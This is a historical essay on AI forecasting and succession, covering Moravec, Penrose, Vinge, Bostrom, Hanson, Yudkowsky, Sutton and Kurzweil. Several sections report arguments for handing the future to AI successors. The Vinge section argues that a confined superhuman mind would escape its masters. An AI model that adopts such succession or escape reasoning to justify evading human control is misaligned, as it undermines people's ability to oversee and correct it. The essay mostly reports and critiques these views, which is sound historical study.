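In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion ops before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do the same by 2030. The section on the personal computer is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. Elsewhere in the book he describes the robot that will work alongside people "in half a century", or around 2038. Some later writers say that he predicted human-level AI by 2010, an easy mistake to make because he called the machine of 2010 "a humanlike computer". The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose gave the figure as forty years when he reviewed the book, which is much closer to its meaning. When Virginia Tech assembled 10 trillion ops from 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004, for about $6 million, Moravec recorded it only as a hardware milestone.

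Moravec focused on cheap machines for an economic reason. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", and that human-level machines would make sense once their brains cost about $1,000. One reader, David Villa, objected that the first such machine could help to design better ones and would be worth far more than one person's labour. This is Good's argument, and Moravec replied that too few people with money believed it. AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so this part of his reasoning has not held up. The price would also keep falling. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* gives the example of a human-level AI that costs $1 million in 2020, $1,000 in 2030 and $1 in 2040.

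### Moravec's paradox

The retina also mattered to Moravec because he had spent years trying to make robots see, and had concluded that seeing was harder than most of what people call thinking. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers at MIT and Stanford were surprised when they connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often did worse than a six-month-old baby. By the time of the essay, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but nobody could build a reliable robot to move the pieces.

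Tasks that people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Others had noticed this too, but it is now known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and their brains have become very good at both. Abstract reasoning, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought" in *Mind Children*, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He argued that people therefore do it badly, and that until recently they had no competitors to compare themselves with.

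He also estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more capable than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. He put common sense in this last group too, giving the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. In his version of the paradox, then, computers are bad at much ordinary thinking as well as at seeing and walking.

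The 1998 paper pictures this as a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and memorising facts are in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving are in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination are on the peaks. Computing power is a slowly rising flood. This picture makes a stronger claim than the paradox, which is that some skills need far more computing than people had assumed. The flood implies that computing is all they need and that machines will acquire them in order of height.

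### Four generations of robots

Moravec proposed developing the software by retracing the evolution of animals. Researchers would add abilities a few at a time, each useful enough to sell, and the income would pay for the next. He gave the dates below in 1991 and the computing power figures in 1999, when he still expected human-level robots by 2040.

| Generation | Dates | Power | Comparable animal | New ability |
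|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 5,000 MIPS | Lizard | Runs programs for almost any simple chore |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learns from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Rehearses tasks in a simulation |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 100 million MIPS | Human | Reasons and generalises |

Moravec illustrated his four generations of robots with one that makes beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen and bangs its elbow on a cabinet. A first-generation robot would keep banging its elbow until its owner moved it or the manufacturer changed the program. A second-generation robot would have weighted alternatives at each step. A collision would lower the weight of the action it had just taken, so it would gradually switch to the other hand. A third-generation robot would use a model of the kitchen to simulate making the dish many times first,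 so its elbow would hit cabinets only in the simulation. The fourth generation would combine this model with a reasoning program. Reasoning programs had always needed people to prepare tidy information for them, and the simulation would now provide it.

From the first row to the last, computing power grows 20,000-fold over thirty years, slightly slower than doubling every two years. Moravec gave the robots a much slower schedule than the hardware. He expected home computers to match the brain before 2030 and allowed the robots another decade or so to make use of that power. This forecast is more careful than critics of the hardware argument usually acknowledge. However, he gave only a sentence to the hardest part, building the simulators for the third generation. That would be "a huge undertaking involving thousands of programmers", and he had no way of estimating how long it would take them.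 In 1991 he also listed neural networks, along with fuzzy logic, among the fads of the previous decade.

### The heirs

In the 1970s Moravec argued that machines would outcompete people because they were cheaper and could live in space. *Mind Children* and the essays around it present the same takeover as an inheritance. In 1991 he wrote that people have two kinds of heredity, one in their DNA and the other in a culture that passes from mind to mind. He argued that culture already held much more information and changed much faster, and that it could carry on without human bodies once robots were fully intelligent. He called the robots "the children of our minds" because they would learn people's skills and share their goals. He expected production to move into space and leave the Earth as a subsidised nature preserve, where "meek humans would inherit the earth" while the machines took the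 rest of the universe.

Moravec's tone varied with his audience. *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 interview with him for *Wired*, reported that he expected robots to displace people and was not worried, because the robots would love people. According to Elon University's collection of old predictions about technology, he said in that interview that the machines would "render us extinct in our present form" and that this was "the best thing we could hope for". The same collection records him saying there that robots would no more mean extinction than a new generation of children does for its parents. In *Scientific American* four years later, he described a future in which people live like comfortable retirees. Companies would run without human employees or investors, and people would still write the laws that govern those companies.

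These statements are consistent only if the robots count as a continuation of humanity. Moravec thought they would, because they would inherit human goals and values. But he also expected them to evolve rapidly under competition. He told Platt, in a passage that Elon University also preserves, that this pressure would drive machines to rebuild themselves on a subatomic scale. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said. Such competition would presumably change the machines' goals as thoroughly as their bodies, and Moravec never explained what would preserve the goals and values they inherited from humans.

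Moravec wrote that people who wanted to join the robots could have their minds moved into computers. *Mind Children* retells the operation from his essays of the 1970s, now with a robot surgeon that replaces the brain one thin layer at a time. The book also adds a gentler method. Surgeons would install a tiny monitor in the corpus callosum, which joins the two halves of the brain. A computer would use the monitor to build a model of the person's thinking, then begin to add messages of its own. As the brain aged, the computer would take over whatever functions it lost, and by the time the brain died the whole mind would be in the machine. In the 1991 version, the patient turns the new mind's speed control up to 10,000, finds that conversations with old friends take far too long, and removes some of the capacity for boredom.

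In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*, the poet and novelist Brad Leithauser (1989) found the book "thought-provoking on every page". He thought Moravec's frank account of how hard it is to make a robot see earned some respect for his wilder predictions. But he found some of the wording misleading. Moravec proposes to call a robot's success signals "pleasure" and its danger signals "pain", then drops the quotation marks and writes as if machines had feelings. Leithauser allowed that Moravec might be right to assume that minds are a kind of machine, and thought most experts would probably agree, but he called it unwise to pass over the controversy.

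His deeper objection applies even if uploading works. He suggested that mortality shapes human life so completely that an immortal person might not be human, and that people might make themselves extinct on the day they made themselves immortal. Art would suffer too, because a reader of *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* shares the characters' helplessness before death. Moravec partly concedes this loss of humanity in his own story, where the patient's friends complain that he has become more like the machines and Moravec answers, "That's life."

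### Penrose's three positions

Penrose's review appeared in The New York Review of Books in February 1990, shortly after he had published his own book on minds and computers, *The Emperor's New Mind*. He accepted that, for someone who already believes the brain is a computer, Moravec's case "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one", although too little was known about the brain for the extrapolation to carry much weight. His objection was that Moravec treated this belief as the only one available. Penrose described three:

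1. The brain's activity is a computation, and any machine that carries out the right computation is conscious, whatever its parts are made of. Penrose called this strong AI.
2. A computer could simulate everything the brain does, and so control a robot exactly as a person would, but the simulation would not be conscious. Penrose credited this view to the philosopher John Searle.
3. Conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate, so a computer cannot even reproduce what the brain does. This was Penrose's own view.

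If strong AI is right, people will eventually have to face something like the future Moravec described, though perhaps later than he thought. On Penrose's own view the takeover never happens, because computers will always lack genuine understanding and people will continue to guide them. Searle's view leads to the worst outcome, in which the robots take over on schedule, people surrender even their bodies to them, and nobody is left who is aware of anything. Moravec's timetable doesn't rule this out, since a robot could pass every test of ability and still be insentient.

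Penrose applied the same worry to the surgery, in which the patient uses a button to compare each piece of brain with its simulation. He wrote that the cortex is subtle and that a patient might well fail to notice that a small part had stopped working. As more of the brain went, less of the person would remain to notice the loss, and awareness could fade away undetected. This is a good objection to the button, because an accurate simulation makes the patient say that everything feels the same whether or not it does. The test can therefore show that the program is accurate, but not that anyone has survived. Moravec argues separately in *Mind Children* that a person is a pattern and not a particular piece of tissue, and he needs that argument because his account of the operation assumes its conclusion.

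Penrose also disliked the comparisons with animals. Moravec rated the robots of the day as equivalent to spiders, and Penrose remarked that he would like to see a robot spin a web. He argued that "equivalence" was the wrong word because a spider's nervous system does only what a spider needs, while a general-purpose computer that could do the same would have to be vastly more powerful than the spider in every other respect. Moravec later accepted much of this, writing in 1998 that a general-purpose machine might use ten or more times the resources of a specialised one, and that his ratings were for the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate each animal.

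Penrose's "main complaint" was that readers could not tell established fact from wild speculation. His best example is Moravec's idea for resurrecting the dead, in which future computers would run the laws of physics backwards to recover every detail of the past, including everyone who had ever lived. Moravec thought this "might be fun". Penrose called it a total misconception, because nobody could ever know the present state of the world accurately enough, however fast the computer. Moravec had put this idea a few chapters after an estimate based on measured prices and counted nerve fibres. Penrose's complaint is fair, and it helps explain why some readers dismissed the estimate along with the rest.

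### Moravec's answer

Moravec replied five years later in a review of Penrose's next book, *Shadows of the Mind*, for the journal *PSYCHE*. Penrose's argument there starts from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. For any program that certifies mathematical proofs and never makes a mistake, one can construct a sentence that amounts to "this program cannot certify this sentence". If the program certified it, the sentence would be false, so a program that makes no mistakes never will, and the sentence is therefore true. Penrose held that people can see that it is true, and concluded that human mathematicians cannot be running any such program.

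Penrose had dramatised this as a conversation in which a robot goes mad on hearing the sentence and its maker switches it off. Moravec (1995) continued the scene in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*. In his version, the robot was only pretending, and the maker is Penrose in a mask, busy with a 25,000-page rebuttal. The robots have been keeping him alive out of gratitude, because his failure to defend human superiority persuaded everyone else to give it up.

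The robot can assert the sentence as confidently as Penrose can, by using a second, separate proof system. It then offers Penrose a sentence about himself: "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Anyone else can see that this is true, but Penrose cannot believe it without making a mistake. If this limitation doesn't show that Penrose lacks understanding, a similar one shouldn't show that a machine does. Moravec has Penrose object that this is only the old liar paradox in sloppy English. The objection is reasonable, because Gödel's sentences are precise mathematical statements.

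Moravec's argument about mistakes is stronger. Penrose's case works only if the program never errs and people know that it never errs. Moravec suggested that mathematicians hold inconsistent beliefs and keep them apart, and that a robot could do the same. He mentioned a geometry program from the 1950s that checked each proposition against a numerical diagram before trying to prove it. Rounding errors made the diagrams inconsistent, but using them still made the program much better. The limit that Penrose drew from Gödel's theorem does not apply to a reasoner that sometimes contradicts itself. If people are such reasoners, their ability to see mathematical truths does not prove that they are more than computers.

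The dialogue deals only with Penrose's own view and does not discuss the possibility of insentient robots. In *Scientific American* in 1999, Moravec came closer to giving Penrose what he had asked for. He stated his assumptions, that minds arise entirely from physical law and that computers can simulate physical law, and wrote that there was "room for brilliant people to disagree". He said he would be proved wrong if robots still could not acquire some human or animal skill after their computers had become powerful enough to match the whole brain. He offered no comparable test for consciousness. He suggested that a third-generation robot would have "a kind of consciousness". Such a robot could say that it had put candles on the table because its owner liked them and it liked to please its owner. Searle's supporters would say that being able to talk this way does not make a robot conscious.

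### Sutton and the return of succession

The idea of robots as heirs has come back since 2023. Its best-known defender is Richard Sutton, the author of *The Bitter Lesson* and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton, at a 2023 conference in Toronto, called it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones. Sutton argued that some AI systems might deserve to be treated more like citizens than tools, and warned that systems held in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as "successors". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google agreed with much of this. He added that the historical record has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, which is hard to accept given how many species people have wiped out, often without meaning to.

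Sutton gave the argument its clearest form in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so there will be superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

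He concluded that succession to AI or to technologically augmented humans was inevitable. He encouraged people to welcome it as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust and stars, planets, and life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but people would understand the intelligence they designed and could therefore improve it. He thought people could choose whether to see such machines as offspring or as strangers.

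Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and last are open to doubt. Countries that agree on very little have limited some technologies, such as chemical weapons, so the lack of a world government does not show that nobody can slow down or stop. Intelligence is also a poor guide to power among people. Sutton said in the interview that most of humanity has no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, and those who do have influence did not get it by being the cleverest. Moravec's economic version avoids this difficulty, because it requires only that machines do the same work for less money.

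Patel objected to welcoming the machines. Calling them family doesn't settle much, he said, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a generation of them. He added that someone in Russia in the 1900s who wanted change would have been wise to ask what kind. He proposed treating AI as parents treat children, letting them choose their careers but trying to make them honest and unwilling to do harm. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach and thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist on how the future should go, but he agreed that change should be voluntary. This is a large concession, because if most people do not want to be succeeded, a voluntary succession may never happen, and succession could be inevitable only if it did not need their consent.

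Moravec would probably have sided with Patel about the children. He thought his heirs were worth having because they would share human goals, whereas Sutton is willing to let them choose their own. Sutton's confidence comes partly from his politics. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he argued in Edmonton for "decentralized cooperation" between people and machines with different goals. In Shanghai in September 2025, he said that organisations and people who benefit from the fear of AI were stoking it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). The subtitle of Faggella's episode *Richard Sutton*, part of a podcast series about what would make a "worthy successor", gives his view as "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". Even if that is true, people alive today have a good deal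 of influence over which machines get built, and governments can change the economic incentives to which the companies building them are responding.

A more recent essay from Forethought, a research organisation, makes a moral case for handing the future over to AI. It argues that a future guided by something close to current human values would probably miss almost all of the value that is possible, and that AI systems might do better. The essay considers the objections that a handoff would disenfranchise people or gradually disempower them, and that machines might discover moral truths which people would find alien. It treats whether to hand over and when to do so as separate questions, but expresses some worry that short-term measures to prevent a handoff make it less likely ever to happen. That worry has to be weighed against the risk that people who hand over control may be unable to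 take it back if the machines turn out to value the wrong things, whereas people who wait can still hand it over later.

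## Vinge's singularity and its first followers, 1983 to 2000

Vernor Vinge came to the subject through a story he could not write. In "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), experimenters raise a chimpanzee to human intelligence, and Vinge wanted to follow it with a story about the first human to get similar treatment. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author can easily imagine a faster spaceship, but to write convincingly about a mind far cleverer than his own, he would have to think its thoughts. Vinge was asking what anyone could say about the world after such minds arrived, while Moravec was working out when that would happen.

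Vinge published the idea in January 1983, in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own writings, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he gives no date for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence beyond "soon". History would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the space-time at the centre of a black hole. Vinge complained that this already made it impossible to write realistic stories about an interstellar future. A writer setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

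### Four routes and a window of dates

The dates came ten years later, in a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, as later reprints call the paper, listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might appear:

1. Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
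2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up".
3. The links between people and computers become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve natural human intellect.

The variety of routes gave Vinge confidence, presumably because one might succeed where another failed. But the first three depended on better computer hardware, and in his 2003 annotations to the paper he added that the fourth did too, indirectly. A long halt in hardware progress would therefore have delayed all four.

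In the paper's abstract, Vinge predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. In the text he went further and predicted that the intelligence itself would be created within that time. Charles Platt, the writer who later interviewed Moravec for *Wired*, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Vinge repeated the gibe and answered it with calendar dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." This was an improvement, because a forecast of "thirty years from now" can be renewed forever. The forecast is still loose, because Vinge gave no probability for his range of dates and success by any of the four routes would count, though a machine that merely equalled people would not.

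He based the window on the steady trend in hardware, and some others had made similar estimates. In August 1992 Thinking Machines, the computer company that Danny Hillis had co-founded, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants agreed with Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's hardware, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, in which case the machines might be ten billion times too weak. Making up that shortfall would take 33 doublings, or 66 years at two years each. Vinge thought the Singularity might then never happen, because engineers would lack the machine help they needed to design ever more complicated chips.

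Vinge's window is close to the majority's range for hardware alone. But he also expected the software to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would probably have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. Hardware that arrived at the late end of the range would come after 2030, even before allowing any extra time for the software.

### Why prediction would fail

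Vinge's argument rests partly on speed. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can test possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. Because these machines could also design their own successors, as Good had argued, Vinge thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye".

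Speed alone produces only what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind that runs faster. He doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would differ in kind, and Vinge looked for the difference in communication. Minds with links much faster than speech or writing could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. He thought that ordinary notions of good and evil assume separate, stable minds, so it was hard to say whether such a world would be good.

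Vinge wrote in his 1993 paper that hard-science-fiction writers feel "an opaque wall across the future". In a 1995 *Wired* interview preserved by Elon University, he said that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". Yet the paper describes several worlds beyond the wall, including one he thought might be scarier than extinction, in which roughly human minds survive as obsessive components of larger ones.

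### Why nobody could stop it

"But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote. He argued that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the Singularity, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Whoever forbade such advances would only ensure that someone else got them first. He rejected building rules into the machines for the same reason. Rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals.

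Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He argued that the captives would surely find a way out over some years of their own time.

Vinge's argument from competition works well against one country or company stopping alone, but less well against all of them agreeing to stop, because nobody would then gain the advantage that the others gave up. To rule out such an agreement, he needed to show that governments either could not detect cheating or could not punish it, but he did not try to. He did allow that people could influence how the Singularity began, noting that even the largest avalanche starts with something small.

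For a time Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification, his term for the routes through networks and interfaces, would be safer than AI. He thought it would probably be easier too, because the hardest problems of development were already solved in people. A person with a PhD and a good workstation, he wrote, could probably get full marks in any written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and later noticed that Good had suggested such teams in 1965. He also thought that even 100 bits a second, sent directly from the brain, would be of great use to stroke patients. But amplifying individuals, he wrote, would create "a rather sinister elite" whom evolution had taught to treat competition as deadly. He came to suspect that a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

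### Bostrom's range

Vinge had relied on other people's estimates of the brain. In 1998 Bostrom made one of his own, in a journal of futures studies. He counted 100 billion neurons with about 5,000 synapses each. If signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second and carry 5 bits each, the total is around 10¹⁷, or 100 quadrillion, ops. This figure assumes that the brain has no redundancy, so he treated it as an upper limit. For the lower limit he used Moravec's 100 trillion ops. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 trillion ops, which gave him these dates:

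| Power needed | If speed doubles every 12 months | If speed doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion ops | 2004 | 2008 |
| 100 quadrillion ops | 2015 | 2024 |

The dates are for the world's best supercomputers, and Bostrom allowed up to another decade before AI researchers could use machines as fast. The second row is also less reliable than the first by his own standard, because both its dates fall after 2012, beyond which he did not trust Moore's law to hold.

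Bostrom did more than Moravec or Vinge to explain where the software would come from. When experimenters redirected the visual nerves of newborn ferrets into the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. In people who lost their sight early in life, the visual cortex can help with reading Braille. The cortex therefore seems to be a general-purpose learner, and researchers might need to copy only a few learning rules and some initial wiring. Bostrom put the date when neuroscientists would know enough at 2012, which he called a wild guess.

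He correctly expected general learning methods to matter more than hand-written knowledge, but he was wrong about which method. He thought backpropagation, which adjusts each connection in a neural network according to its contribution to the error, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train their largest systems.

IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion ops by October 2005, and Bostrom noted in a postscript that computers had passed Moravec's estimate without any dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He had said at the start of the paper that he would outline the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the century. In another postscript, in 2008, he wrote that there was also a case against expecting it, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

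### The exchange of 1998

In the same year Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec's case for hardware, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. He published the 13 comments he received, with Vinge's replies, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Two weeks of open debate followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, technology enthusiasts who had gathered around the philosopher Max More and his magazine *Extropy*. They hoped to live indefinitely, upload their minds and avoid government interference.

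Minsky, Moravec and Good were invited to comment, but none of them did. Most of those who commented already expected human-level AI. Vinge remarked that they criticized his claims about what would happen after that, instead of making the objection he usually met, that machines could never equal people.

Hanson disputed the idea of runaway self-improvement. Engineers make the easiest improvements first, so making oneself cleverer may get harder at least as quickly as one gets cleverer. Students learn how to learn, yet the value of extra schooling eventually falls. Computers had made chip designers far more productive for decades, but Moore's law had not accelerated, because chips had become harder to design. In economic terms, a faster mind makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but does not permanently increase its growth rate. Hanson did expect a transition to much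 faster growth at some point, but in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), he concluded from historical trends that it might be another century and a half away, long after Vinge's 2030.

Vinge had no comparable model. He argued mostly by analogy with past accelerations, and said that machines able to run simulations faster than brains could plausibly produce another. During the open debate, Hanson replied that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years although brains had become no faster, and that huge recent gains in computer speed had done little to accelerate it. This is a serious objection to any simple link between processor speed and progress, but a weaker one to the idea that machines will speed up progress once they can do all of a researcher's job, since no computer of the period could do that.

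Hanson also rejected the comparison, popular with Vinge's admirers, of people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. He argued that goldfish have no abstract understanding, whereas people have language and general concepts and can understand a good deal about more capable minds if someone explains them. Bostrom added that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it better. He thought the values of whoever built the first superintelligence would help predict what it would do.

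Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and retreated to the milder claim that progress after the Singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress before it. He even described a superhuman being that people could partly understand, with a self-aware part no deeper than a person's and extraordinarily good intuition beneath it. In *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), a post to the Extropians' list, Hanson said he was mostly satisfied, though Vinge for some reason still liked the word "unknowable". Vinge's retreat matters because the unforeseeable future had distinguished his Singularity from Good's explosion.

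Alexander Chislenko, another Extropian, objected to how forecasters choose trends. He said people had first drawn alarming curves of population and then of energy use, and growth in both had slowed. They had next looked to expansion into space, but moved on to computing power before the space curve could flatten. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge agreed that people watch whatever is about to peak, but replied that computing has a plausible connection with intelligence that the earlier trends lacked. This is a fair reason to take the curve seriously, but it does not show that the curve will continue.

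Max More doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly from human-level AI, or that it would change the world overnight. Fast minds would still have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations. He expected a surge instead of a singularity. Vinge hoped More was right, since a slow transition would be "ever so much safer". He then imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why the Singularity had never come, and offered "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this rule, the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power therefore adds the same fixed amount, and a thousandfold increase adds only about ten times that amount.

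Vinge also suggested how to tell which future was coming. If programmers were still designing large systems by deterministic software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Law over the Singularity. If they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, the Singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Neural networks began to take over AI research in about 2012, so this sign appeared roughly on time. Towards the end of the debate, Vinge ranked a very sudden takeoff first among the possibilities, and second that there would be no Singularity because people would never learn to manage complexity.

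In his 2003 annotations, Vinge still found the window from 2005 to 2030 reasonable, but he now called the failure to organise software the strongest argument against a Singularity, one he noted the 1993 paper had missed. He also distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which control passes to superhuman minds within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. People could plan for a soft takeoff. The worst case he could imagine was a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two countries, with all human judgement surrendered in the last few hours. The possibility of a soft takeoff makes his forecast harder to score, since a transition that takes a century may have no obvious date. In 2007 he gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

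### The Singularitarians

In 1991 an Extropian who called himself Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" for a person who believes that the Singularity will come. Eliezer Yudkowsky later used the word to mean a person who works to bring the Singularity about. He had found the idea of the Singularity in a library copy of *True Names*, in Vinge's note on the chimpanzee story. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled that his first thought was that Vinge was right, and his next was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

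Yudkowsky was seventeen when he announced his essay "Staring Into The Singularity" on 18 November 1996. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) gave the essay's interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The essay supposed that computing speed doubles every two years and that machines take over the research once they match people. The first doubling after that takes two years. The researchers are then twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and the endless series fits into four years. This works only if each doubling needs the same amount of research as the last, which Hanson denied. Yudkowsky dated the starting point to 2021 by extending the hardware trend to an estimate of the brain's power, and he wanted to get there sooner.

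In his contribution to Hanson's exchange, he warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity. The slogan on his T-shirts was "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target and not a prediction. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with this but distrusted the feeling. He observed that many of the most successful ideologies had told people that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not it was true.

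In 1996, Yudkowsky was sure that superintelligent beings would be ethical and that he would therefore survive. By September 1998, he still believed that they would be ethical but no longer thought this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He did not conclude that anyone should slow down, reasoning that humanity would die out eventually anyway and might as well die giving birth to something greater.

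In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) described how to bring about the singularity. Programmers would write a "seed AI" that was less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gained to redesign itself again. He aimed for 2010 and preferred 2005, because he thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out the human race and wanted AI to arrive first. He proposed an open-source project, a commercial AI industry to support it, and a nonprofit institute to pay for the core work. If governments tried to regulate AI, he wanted his supporters to oppose the rules or evade them, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

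The nonprofit began in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky soon dropped the open-source plan in favour of a small private team. The next year the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which asks whether the new mind will be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring", and describes how to design a benevolent one. Over the next few years, Yudkowsky concluded that if benevolence takes careful design, a project that finishes first without it might bring disaster instead of rescue. He came to regard his early plans as dangerous and blamed them on his assumption that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and want to do it.

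The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and Yudkowsky became one of the most prominent people warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In a 2023 article in *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of the largest AI systems. Vinge had thought that competition would defeat any such ban.

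## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, 1990 to 2001

Vinge relied on the steady growth of computing power without trying to explain it, but Kurzweil offered an explanation after years of using the trend to plan his own products. In high school he built a computer that composed music and demonstrated it on national television. By 1990 he had founded companies that sold reading machines for the blind, music synthesizers and speech-recognition software. In *The Singularity*, an interview he gave at 53, Kurzweil compared inventing to surfing because both depend on timing. He said most inventors can get their inventions to work but finish them when the market isn't ready. He began studying how fast technologies improve so that he could time his own inventions.

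Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), combined a history of AI with essays by researchers and philosophers. In it he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 2000, that telephones would translate between languages by 2010, and that completely driverless cars would come well into the first half of the twenty-first century. He estimated that human vision takes 100 trillion multiplications a second, while a typical personal computer at the time performed 100,000. He expected computers with millions or billions of processors to close this billionfold gap, which is thirty doublings.

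Kurzweil's forecast for human-level AI was much less precise than his later ones. He wrote that a machine would pass the Turing test "sometime between 2020 and 2070". In that test, judges converse by text and try to tell the machine from a person. In the interview, he remembered the range as 2020 to 2050 and said he had basically not changed his view.

### Twenty quadrillion calculations a second

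Kurzweil made his best-known estimate of the brain in a magazine column. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, calculated it like this:

1. The brain has about 100 billion neurons.
2. Each has an average of 1,000 connections, which makes 100 trillion connections.
3. Each connection performs about 200 calculations a second, which makes 20 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁶) a second.

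Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is two hundred times Moravec's later figure, mainly because he, like Sandberg, counted the signals between neurons. Kurzweil kept the estimate through 2001, but his date for an affordable machine that could match it moved by eleven years.

In 1992 the Ricoh RN100, a computer built to imitate neurons, could process 128 million connections a second, which made it about 150 million times slower than the brain. Kurzweil reasoned that the number of computing elements and the speed of each would both double every eighteen months, so the machine's power would quadruple in that time and grow about a thousandfold every seven and a half years. At that rate, a personal neural computer would match the brain's speed in twenty years, in 2012, and its memory in 2019. If power only doubled each year, matching the brain's speed would take 27 years.

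*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would match the brain's computing power by around 2020, close to that slower schedule. The book has a chapter each on 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, in which Kurzweil interviews a character named Molly about her life at the time. He predicted that by 2019 there would be reports of computers passing the Turing test, though not under rigorous conditions. By 2029, $1,000 would buy the power of a thousand brains, and machines would routinely pass the test, but people would still be arguing about whether machine intelligence equalled their own. By 2099, people and machines would have merged.

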